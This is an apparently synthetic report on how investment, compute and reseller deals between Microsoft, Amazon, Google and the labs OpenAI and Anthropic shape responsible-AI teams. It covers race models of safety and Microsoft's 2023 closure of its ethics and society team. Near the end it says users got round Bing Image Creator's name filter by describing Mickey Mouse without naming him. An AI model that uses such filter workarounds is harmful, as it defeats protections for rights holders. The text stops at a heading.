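# How Partnerships and Rivalry Between Big Tech and AI Labs Affect Responsible-AI Teams

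## Responsible-AI teams and the deals between technology companies and AI labs

A responsible-AI team is a group of employees whose main job is to find and reduce the harms their own company's AI systems can cause. These teams go by various names, including ethics, responsible AI, safety, alignment and preparedness. Large technology companies such as Microsoft and Google have them, and so do the frontier labs, the companies whose main business is training the most capable AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the best-known independent labs. Google owns another frontier lab, Google DeepMind.

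The technology companies and the independent labs need each other. Microsoft, Amazon and Google invest in the labs, rent them data-centre capacity and sell the labs' models to businesses. All three also build their own models and compete with the labs for customers. A safety reviewer at Microsoft may therefore be checking a partner's model that competes with a Microsoft product.

Partnership and rivalry could each change how many responsible-AI reviewers a company employs, what they work on and whether anyone acts on their findings. The two effects are hard to separate because the same few companies are both partners and rivals.

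### Four kinds of team

Responsible-AI work became a profession only recently. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. In the studies from 2019 to 2022, volunteers did most of the work. Developers found biases by chance or tested for them after a public incident, and some were told by their employers to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities". From 2023 onwards, researchers found specialists with their own job titles and routine tests. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research. Interviews were used in 106 of the studies, so much of the evidence is what practitioners say about their own employers.

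The specialists now do roughly four kinds of work, and Microsoft has a published example of three of them.

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI writes the company's AI rules. It decides which uses of AI to restrict and periodically updates the list, according to Microsoft's entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, through which AI developers publicly report how they manage risk. Microsoft has also rewritten its Responsible AI Standard, the company-wide rulebook. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams contributed, and staff reviewed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*.

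A product-facing team applies the rules to a particular product. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team gives product groups hands-on advice about high-impact uses such as healthcare, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). Before releasing the health assistant Copilot Health, Microsoft consulted more than 250 licensed clinicians. Some companies give this work to a central team that serves many product groups from outside them. Others embed staff in a product group, where they report to its head. Embedded staff are likely to hear about a launch early, but the manager who rates their work is also responsible for the launch date. A central team is more independent but more likely to find out late.

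Red teams and evaluators test the system itself. Red teams deliberately try to make it misbehave to find its faults before release, while evaluators run more standardised tests and score the results. Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out 67 operations in 2024, according to the technology news site DIGIT. That year, Microsoft's pre-deployment reviews and red teaming covered every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells OpenAI's models, and every release of its own small Phi models. Microsoft has since formed an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026).

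The fourth kind of team exists mainly at the frontier labs. An alignment team studies how to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend, and a catastrophic-risk team measures whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI announced its best-known team of this kind, Superalignment, in 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

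Responsible-AI teams depend on others in the company for access and time. Policy writers can do a lot without using a model, but a red team needs a version close to the one customers will use, and an alignment team may need the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) and training records. All of them need time before launch. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners said rapid model updates made it hard to keep safety documentation current.

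Compute, the computing power that companies use to train, test and run models, matters most to the evaluators and alignment researchers. Four people who had worked on or closely with OpenAI's Superalignment team told Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker that the team actually received 1 to 2% of the company's compute, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI #16*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's AI blog. Some researchers believed that OpenAI was saving the better chips for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this.

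Finally, a responsible-AI team needs someone senior to listen to its findings. Microsoft has promised in its OECD entry to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. That promise depends on a release review, a set of checks that a model or product must pass before launch, with a named person or board who can refuse the launch. Without such a review, the team's findings are only advisory. Deng and colleagues found companies in finance, healthcare and hiring that had made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

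### The deals as they stand in December 2026

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is the oldest of these deals. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and became the only company that could sell OpenAI's technology to businesses, and OpenAI agreed to run solely on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* puts Microsoft's total investment at more than $13 billion. OpenAI later needed more computing power than Microsoft could supply. It joined Oracle and SoftBank in Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, and spent almost a year in difficult talks with Microsoft about new terms.

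Microsoft and OpenAI settled in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that it would hold roughly 27% of OpenAI's new for-profit company, a stake worth about $135 billion, and that OpenAI would buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute and gained the freedom to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work) alone or with other partners. Its licence to OpenAI's models and products now runs through 2032 and covers models that OpenAI builds after reaching AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase the announcement does not define. Microsoft also keeps its rights to the model weights and the code for fine-tuning (further training to adapt a model). Its separate right to OpenAI's confidential research methods ends in 2030 at the latest.

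Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement a second time in April 2026. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell its products on any cloud (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI's products will still ship first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to supply the necessary capabilities. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share through 2030, up to a cap that neither company has published. *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (Infobae, 2026) cites a TechCrunch figure of 20% for the rate, which neither company has confirmed. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had fallen to 24% by the end of September 2026. In the quarter ending that month, Microsoft received $10 billion from its dealings with OpenAI, almost 11% of its total revenue.

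Amazon and Google are the largest outside investors in Anthropic, though published figures for Amazon's investment differ. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023 and could invest up to $20 billion more. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, which draws on Bloomberg's reading of the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, reports about $18 billion invested and up to $15 billion to come. Both add up to $33 billion, so the difference is probably over whether one $5 billion instalment counts as paid. The same Hindustan Times article reports that Google has invested about $23 billion and committed another $20 billion. Google has since used $10 billion of that commitment to buy shares alongside the public offering.

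Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reported that Amazon would own 14.7% of Anthropic after its listing and Google 13.7%, according to an amended filing in November 2026. Amazon would own 23.8% if it converted all its notes (loans that the lender can swap for shares), but it chose not to waive a cap on its ownership. None of these shares carries a vote.

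Anthropic in turn has promised its cloud suppliers minimum payments, which it owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Hindustan Times lists $110 billion for Amazon over the years to 2036, $114.5 billion for Google by the end of 2033, and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reported lower figures for Google ($111 billion) and Microsoft ($31 billion). Microsoft's commitment is the newest. Anthropic signed a cloud contract with the company in November 2025, and Microsoft has invested less in Anthropic than Amazon or Google has.

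All three cloud companies resell Claude to their own customers and keep a fee. Reuters calculated in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) that the fee was about 16 cents per dollar of these sales in 2025. By the first half of 2026, these sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue.

Amazon's relationship with OpenAI is newer. Amazon has invested in OpenAI and supplies it with computing power, and the April 2026 revision of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft removed the main obstacle to selling OpenAI's models on Amazon's cloud, Amazon Web Services. When Microsoft and OpenAI announced the change, Neowin expected Amazon to be the first rival cloud provider to offer the models, in *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive*.

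| Technology company and lab | Investor | Supplier of compute | Customer or reseller | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 24% stake (September 2026) | Yes; $250 billion of extra Azure services agreed in 2025 | Licence through 2032; uses the models in Copilot | Yes, with its MAI models |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Yes, smaller than Amazon or Google | Yes; at least $44.9 billion | Resells Claude and uses it in Copilot | Yes, with its MAI models |
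| Amazon and Anthropic | 14.7%, no votes | Yes; at least $110 billion through 2036 | Resells Claude | Yes, with its own models |
| Amazon and OpenAI | Yes | Yes | OpenAI free to sell through Amazon since April 2026 | Yes, with its own models |
| Google and Anthropic | 13.7%, no votes | Yes; at least $114.5 billion through 2033 | Resells Claude | Yes, with Gemini |

Microsoft is increasingly competing with AI labs. In March 2026 its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, gave up direct charge of the consumer version of Copilot, the company's AI assistant, to concentrate on building Microsoft's own models, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman 'freed up' for superintelligence push*. By July Microsoft was sending tens of thousands of Excel and Outlook prompts to its MAI models to spend less on OpenAI's and Anthropic's, though these were still a small fraction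 of its AI traffic, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models*.

### What the contracts contain

The best public source on the contracts is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law. The report is based on an inquiry that began in January 2024, when the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over internal documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

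The findings are limited because staff withheld or blacked out much of the detail to protect trade secrets, stopped collecting documents in September 2024, and focused on competition, giving little attention to safety staff. Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, also dissented in part from the report (Ferguson 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Even so, the staff read contracts and internal papers that nobody outside the companies had seen.

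The cloud companies held equity in the labs and, in several cases, a right to part of their revenue. The labs promised to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud, an arrangement the staff called "circular spending". This protects the investor, who gets some of the cash back as sales and keeps the data centres if the lab fails. One cloud company noted in its documents that it could resell the capacity or use it internally.

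The FTC staff also found that at least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the lab, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. Cloud companies could see sensitive information such as a lab's finances, its customer numbers and the methods it used to develop models. One planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Another described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive, which suggests that it was paying a lab partly to learn how to compete with it. Partnership and rivalry can therefore exist in the same deal.

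### How the deals can affect a responsible-AI team

The published versions of these contract terms do not mention responsible-AI teams, and the FTC staff did not study how the terms affect such teams. The links below are therefore inferences about how the terms could affect these teams through deadlines, authority, money and compute, staff, and published rules.

Contracts can fix launch dates. In at least one of the partnerships the FTC staff examined, the lab could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud, and one cloud company described simultaneous availability as its "core ask". The lab's and the cloud company's reviewers then work towards the same date. The lab's team has followed the model through training, but the cloud company's team may receive it only when it is nearly finished, which could leave them a few days for review. The contract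 could also give them more time, since a lab that may not launch without its partner has to wait for the partner's reviewers. Much depends on whether those reviewers can refuse to approve a launch. Rivalry affects dates more simply, because managers want to respond quickly when a competitor launches.

The investors have less formal authority over the labs than the size of their investments suggests. Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer at Anthropic, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, and Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI in 2024. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the cloud companies could favour their own models, and losing one of them as a reseller would cost it a lot of revenue. An investor could use that commercial leverage to press for looser or tighter safeguards, though these filings contain no evidence that one has.

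Authority is also unclear inside the technology company. Its reviewers can add filters to a lab's model or decline to sell it, but they usually cannot change how the lab trained it. Microsoft is in a stronger position with OpenAI because its licence covers the weights, and the two companies run a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviews frontier models before release.

Deals with technology companies give AI labs money and compute, but they also create financial pressure that can work against safety testing. Anthropic must pay its cloud suppliers regardless of its sales, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that misjudging growth by a year could bankrupt a company in its position. NDTV Profit reports that Amazon's remaining $15 billion will arrive in $5 billion steps as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity, and Google's further money also depends on performance targets.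 Such commitments increase the pressure to serve paying customers, and a safety test that occupies chips for a week uses capacity that could have served them.

The same deals also pay for the chips that safety teams use, sometimes at a discount. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so it was in no immediate danger of having to choose. The Superalignment case suggests that a safety team's share of a lab's compute can matter more to the team than the lab's total. The team reportedly received 1 to 2% of OpenAI's compute, but that does not show that the company's deal with Microsoft caused the shortfall.

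Partnerships can also move staff between companies. At least one allowed engineers from one company to work inside the other's teams, and one company told the FTC that embedded employees were "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Safety knowledge might spread the same way, though the FTC staff report concerns engineering talent. Partnership terms can also drive people out. Amodei was a senior safety-minded researcher at OpenAI when it negotiated its first deal with Microsoft. His top demand was that OpenAI keep its charter promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, another project that came close to AGI first. Just before signing, he found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled in the New Yorker passage that thezvi quotes. According to Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,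 denied at the time that the provision existed. Altman now says he does not remember the exchange. Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left in 2020 to found Anthropic. The same account describes other quarrels with Altman, so the Microsoft clause was at most one reason among several.

Rivalry matters most in published rules. In a safety framework, a lab states publicly which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, and some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets the lab change its safeguards in response to what rivals do. Under such a framework, a safety team can run its tests well and still have the threshold change because of another company's launch. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow frontier development only if the whole industry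 did. He also infers that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to speed up its own AI research. This is one critic's interpretation of a document written for investors, who have reasons to want to hear that the company will keep up.

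## Why competition can reduce safety effort, and when it need not

If Anthropic would slow down only when its rivals did, as Mowshowitz infers, it faces what economists call a collective action problem. Every lab might prefer a slower and safer race, but a lab that slows down alone loses ground. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem for AI, and several later models build on it.

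### The race model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

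A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", but for companies it is easier to think of it as how much worse it is to come second than to win. At e = 0 a company does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When μ is large, teams differ so much in ability that a shortcut on safety rarely decides the race.

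Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to reality, because AI groups know their resources but not how hard the problem is. All the teams then face the same choice, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a safety level at which no team gains by changing only its own level. To find it, let every team choose safety level s, and suppose one team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε.

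1. The cut raises the team's score by ε. Because capabilities spread evenly over a range of length μ, this raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, however many rivals it has.
2. Winning is worth s to the team on average, and losing is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the expected gain from the cut is εse/μ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.
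4. At the equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(ne). If μ is at least ne, the formula gives 1 or more and every team chooses complete safety.

Extra teams lower safety because a team with many rivals will probably lose. It therefore has less reason to worry about the danger of its own AI, while a shortcut improves its chances as much as before.

When μ = 1 and two teams are full rivals (e = 1), each chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50% and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would expect 0.5, but either could then gain by reducing its own safety level.

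Now suppose the two teams agree that the winner will pay the loser two-sevenths of its winnings. The loser then gets 40% as much as the winner, which has the same effect as lowering e to 0.6, and safety rises to 0.83. If a third team joins on terms that keep e at 0.6, safety drops to 0.56, only a little above its level when the two teams were full rivals.

| Teams | e | Safety each team chooses, capabilities unknown | Chance of disaster, capabilities unknown | Chance of disaster, capabilities public |
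|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 17% | 48% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 44% | 59% |

The last column comes from a different version of the model, in which every team knows every team's capability. The strongest team always wins, but a close runner-up forces it to cut safety to stay ahead. A partnership's revenue share lowers e, but the partnership may also reveal capabilities, since FTC staff found that cloud companies could see their partners' finances and development methods. In the example, two teams that share revenue and know each other's capabilities have a 48% chance of disaster, only slightly lower than for two full rivals who know nothing about capabilities.

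Information has the opposite effect if companies can respond to each other over time, which Armstrong's teams cannot do because they choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leader gets ahead of the safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels, either pattern can last. Hiding new capabilities until launch makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

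*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) formally adds profit-sharing to the race model. In the model, the winner donates part of its profits to good causes instead of paying a rival. This also narrows the gap between winning and losing, which increases safety. The agreement takes effect only if every competitor signs.

Revenue shares between technology companies and labs usually run one way. Suppose an investor receives 40% of a lab's winnings if the lab wins, and the lab gets nothing if the investor wins. With μ = 1 again, the race model gives a safety level of about 0.71 for the investor and 0.63 for the lab. The investor is more careful because it loses less by coming second. The lab has a better chance of winning against a slower rival, so it also has more to lose from a disaster.

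### How much a safety team can do in a race

Slowing capability research may reduce risk more than devoting more compute to safety. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that each put half their compute into more capable models and 5% into safety. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If every lab raised its safety share to 25%, the chance would fall to about 54%. A common limit on the share of compute that goes to capability research would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If only one lab adopted the limit, the benefit would be much smaller, because its rivals would slow down only partially.

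Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and it is not an estimate of the real risk. The gap between 54% and 4% also depends on Gan's assumption that half of normal safety learning accumulates with time and needs no dedicated compute. If safety knowledge depends more on staff and chips than Gan assumes, a bigger team would help more. Either way, a safety team that gains staff but loses review time may be worse off.

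### What a partner changes

All the teams in the race model are rivals, but a cloud company that invests in a lab also gains from the lab's early launch, through its shares in the lab and the circular spending that the FTC staff described. The stake makes the investor less worried about losing to the lab, but it also gives the investor a reason to hurry the lab along, because a safety delay would postpone the investor's income. Armstrong's formula includes only the first effect, so the 0.83 in the worked example is probably too optimistic for a real partnership.

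A partner may also become a competitor. As Microsoft builds up its own MAI models, OpenAI's success may hurt it more, which would raise e even if the contract stays the same. A partner also may not see the lab's safety level, in which case it cannot reward the lab for being careful. For example, a reseller receives a finished model and some test results, and may not know which tests the lab skipped.

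Some newer models include investors, though none covers everything in these deals. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models companies that finance a winner-take-most contest with debt and circular stakes. In the model, they invest about 50% more than is efficient and commit early to get a head start, which makes a bust more likely. The paper supports the idea that the deals create financial pressure, but it has no safety variable, so it cannot show whether that pressure harms safety teams.

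Partners' money can also pay for safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. The more firms there are, the larger the share each spends on speed. More money per firm always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on risk depends on the number of competitors. When there are few, extra resources can lower the risk because developers can afford both speed and safety, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work. When there are many, the effect reverses.

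Cheap compute can also either improve or reduce safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidizing a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its competitors usually improves overall safety, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more careful often reduces it. A cloud company that offers a discount to a lab with a good safety reputation might therefore increase the danger if the lab is only somewhat more careful than its competitors.

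*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) comes closest to modelling a company that buys a lab's model. In it, one provider sells a language model to several competing businesses, which pay for any accidents, such as a chatbot giving customers bad legal advice. Competition generally leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because each wants lower accident costs than its rivals. The provider may spend too little on safety, because bargaining over fees leaves it with only part of the benefit. It spends more if its profit comes from a flat subscription charged on top of its running costs than if it comes from each unit of use.

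Even here, competition does not always help, because more buyers can mean lower profits for each and less money for safety. Tsoy also covers only everyday errors, not the catastrophic risks where Armstrong and colleagues expect competition to cause problems.

A safety rule that applies to only one partner can lead the other to do less. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a company that builds a general AI system and another that adapts it. A weak safety requirement on the adapter alone lets the builder cut its own effort, since the adapter must make up the difference, and the final product can end up less safe than with no rule. Suitable requirements on both companies avoid this. Tsoy does not find this backfiring effect and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler assumptions about costs and competition.

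### When safety pays

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, think the most likely reason is that unsafe drugs cost their makers money. Customers pay less for products they distrust, a bad reputation lasts, courts award damages, and regulators can impose fines or block a sale.

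A simple game shows how a penalty can change a lab's choice. Suppose two labs each earn 3 if both are careful and 1 if both are careless. If only one is careless, it earns 4 and the careful lab earns 0. Each lab then does better by being careless, whatever the other does. A penalty of 2 for carelessness makes being careful the better choice in both cases. With a careful rival, a lab now earns 3 if it is careful and 2 if it is careless. With a careless rival, it earns 0 if it is careful and loses 1 if it is careless.

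Askell and colleagues argue that these incentives are weaker in AI than in older industries. Customers cannot easily judge the safety of a complex model, any more than airline passengers can judge aviation software. Damages work only if someone can trace the harm to a company that can afford to pay, and regulators may not understand the technology well enough to write good rules. Many victims are also not customers, such as a defendant whom a biased court algorithm rates as dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar point about diffuse or delayed harms, and warns that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind faster ones.

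*Trust or Check?* (2026), which models developers and users who adapt to each other, finds that when checking takes few resources and penalties are serious, developers tend to build safe systems and users adopt them widely. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes that compulsory insurance could supply some of the checking, because insurers would demand minimum safeguards before covering a frontier lab.

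The right penalty may be less than the full cost of the harm. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms release AI that may prove unsafe. A monopolist's timing matches society's interests if the share of the harm it pays for equals its profit as a share of the total benefit to itself and consumers. If consumers gain four times as much as the company, it should pay for a fifth of the harm. Full liability would make it too cautious, because it would bear all the harm but receive only part of the benefit.

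Two competitors can still release too early under such a rule if being first brings a large advantage. The risk is greater when their systems share the same underlying technology, because if one proves safe, the other probably will too, which makes an early start worth more. But a firm may also wait and learn from its rival's launch. Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers often do better than pioneers, and firms in such markets have less reason to rush.

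### What each view predicts for a safety team

Safety effort includes headcount, time, compute and authority, so a company can cut it without dismissing anyone. If the race view is right, a company will move people and chips from safety to product work when a close rival launches a model or a new competitor enters. The race view also predicts that cuts will fall mainly on work that delays a release, such as pre-launch testing, and that companies that are behind will cut most. In a version of Armstrong's model where each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a two-player race game also made unsafe choices when they fell behind. A competitor clause in a safety framework would make such cuts easier to justify.

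If commercial incentives dominate, teams should grow where failures cost the company money. A company that sells AI to hospitals or banks would probably hire reviewers, red teamers and compliance staff, especially after a lawsuit or a public failure. Alignment and catastrophic-risk researchers would probably benefit less, because most of the people they protect are not customers. A company could therefore expand its responsible-AI office and shrink its alignment team in the same year.

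Tsoy's model implies that a lab will employ fewer safety staff than its customers would jointly be willing to pay for, though more as the number of customers grows. It also implies that a technology company reselling or adapting the lab's AI model will hire more safety staff when it competes with other sellers and fewer when the lab does more of the safety work itself. A smaller team at Microsoft might therefore mean that OpenAI had taken over some of its testing. Cuts at both companies soon after a rival's launch would fit the race model better.

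## Moving a partner's model into products: Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft closed one of its responsible-AI teams, ethics and society, while it was putting OpenAI's models into its products. The team was part of the company's AI organisation and helped product designers apply Microsoft's AI principles. Most of the public evidence about its last months comes from *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, which Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton published in Platformer on 14 March 2023. They drew on interviews with current and former employees, an internal memo and audio of a staff meeting.

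### From 30 people to none

The team was largest in 2020, with about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. It invented Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagined the harms their product might cause during development. The Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's principles, but people in product groups often could not see how these applied to them. A former employee said the team's job was to show product groups how the principles applied, and to create rules "in areas where there were none".

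By 2022 the team was looking for risks in Microsoft's adoption of OpenAI's technology. Microsoft received a new model from OpenAI that summer and immediately gathered testers to probe it, according to Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, whom Chambers quoted in the trade magazine Technology Record. In October, Microsoft reorganised the team, leaving it with about seven people and transferring most of the others elsewhere in the company.

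Platformer obtained audio of the meeting in which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, explained the decision to the team. He described "very very high" pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to get OpenAI's latest models and their successors into customers' hands "at a very high speed". Montgomery said much of the team would move because of that pressure.

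One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, saying the team had always worried about Microsoft's negative effects on society and that these were significant. Montgomery said he did not think he would, because "the pressures remain the same". He also told staff the team was not going away, but that product teams would do more of the work and the central hub would give up some of its responsibilities.

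The remaining members said the team was now too small to carry out its plans easily. On 6 March 2023, about five months after the reorganisation and a month after the launch of the AI-powered Bing, Montgomery told them on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team. One employee said the decision had "exposed the business to risk and human beings to risk".

### Layoffs, OpenAI and Google

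The seven jobs were part of the 10,000 layoffs Microsoft announced in January 2023. According to Mackie (2023), in *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft*, the company also eliminated other whole teams, including those behind the virtual-reality platform AltspaceVR and the Mixed Reality Toolkit. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, points out that jobs that seem redundant are an obvious target in layoffs. The ethics and society team may well have seemed redundant by then, because Microsoft had already moved most of its members to other groups.

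The layoffs do not explain why Microsoft moved most of the team's members in the October reorganisation, about three months before it announced the cuts. Montgomery explained the move privately to the people it affected, and he had little reason to invent pressure from his own bosses. This is fairly strong evidence that the rush to ship OpenAI's models shrank the team. The evidence that it also caused the final closure in March is weaker, because nobody has published a comparable recording about that decision.

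Crampton explained both steps differently in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023). She wrote that in 2022 the company invested in the team responsible for the Azure OpenAI Service and moved ethics and society staff into user research and design teams to add specialist expertise there. She said it then made the "hard decision" to wind down the rest of the ethics and society team. She attributed this to Microsoft's experience of which structures work best, and did not mention the layoffs or any pressure to ship products.

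Her account and Montgomery's can both be true, since executives in a hurry may sincerely believe that ethics specialists are more useful inside the teams shipping products. But Montgomery's account also explains the timing, which a general preference for embedding staff does not.

The partnership gave Microsoft AI models to put in its products, and competition pushed it to move quickly. In October 2022 OpenAI had not yet launched ChatGPT and Google had not announced its own chatbot, so Microsoft was not reacting to a rival's chatbot. But employees told Platformer that leaders had lost interest in the team's long-term thinking as the company concentrated on shipping AI tools faster than its rivals. When Microsoft relaunched Bing, it told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion in annual revenue.

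It is unlikely that Microsoft needed fewer safety staff because OpenAI was doing more of the work. Montgomery did not give that reason in the remarks that Platformer published, and the team's best-known work was about problems that OpenAI's own model and terms of service had created.

### The Image Creator memo

Bing Image Creator uses OpenAI's DALL-E to turn written prompts into pictures. Members of the ethics and society team described its risks to Microsoft's brand in a 2022 memo. In tests, a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or sculpture, had produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". The staff expected artists to complain and the publicity to hurt Microsoft.

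They also thought few artists had consented to the use of their work as training data. OpenAI had changed its terms to give DALL-E users full ownership of the images they made, and the staff thought it "ethically suspect" to promise ownership to someone whose image replicated another person's work.

The memo was about harm to artists, but the staff's arguments were largely about harm to Microsoft. Nothing in Platformer's account suggests that the team could stop a launch, and if it could only advise, this was a sensible way to persuade executives.

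The staff suggested several ways to reduce the risk, including two safeguards:

- Microsoft could block prompts that contained the names of living artists.
- It could build a marketplace that would offer an artist's own work to anyone who searched for that artist's name.

Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither. The company replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the concerns in the memo, and that the memo had prompted more work by its responsible-AI staff. Platformer did not report what the modifications were. Both accounts could be accurate if Microsoft made other changes.

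Microsoft launched the tool in the same month that it cut the team. In *Our commitment to making the new Image Creator from Microsoft Bing fun*, company vice president Ben-Zur (2022) announced a limited preview in selected markets on 20 October. Ben-Zur wrote that the company was "intentionally taking our time" to learn from feedback before a wider release. The limited preview was a precaution, but it tested the tool on the public without the safeguards the team had asked for.

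When Microsoft released the tool more widely in March 2023, it included OpenAI's safeguards and added its own, according to Microsoft's *Create images with your words* (2023). Microsoft also came to let living artists report their names, after which it would limit images associated with them, according to PC Gamer's *Bing's AI image generator allows artists to 'limit' its access*. This was weaker than blocking the names from the start, as the team had wanted, because artists first had to discover that the tool existed and could imitate them.

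The publicity problem came in November 2023, when users were making realistic Disney posters of their dogs. Microsoft modified the image generator after the posters raised copyright concerns. It told the Financial Times that artists, celebrities and organisations would be able to request limits on images tied to their names and brands, according to Boing Boing's *Microsoft's Bing can't stop people from generating Mickey Mouse* (2023).

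People soon got around the restrictions and generated pictures of Mickey Mouse by describing him without using his name. The team's proposed block on artists' names would probably have made imitation harder without stopping it, because users could still have described an artist's style, although that is harder than describing a cartoon mouse.

The consent problem the memo raised was harder to fix with a filter, because OpenAI had already trained the model. In February 2023, before Microsoft closed the team, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes a rival image generator, and accused it of training on more than 12 million Getty images without proper permission.

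### What Microsoft kept

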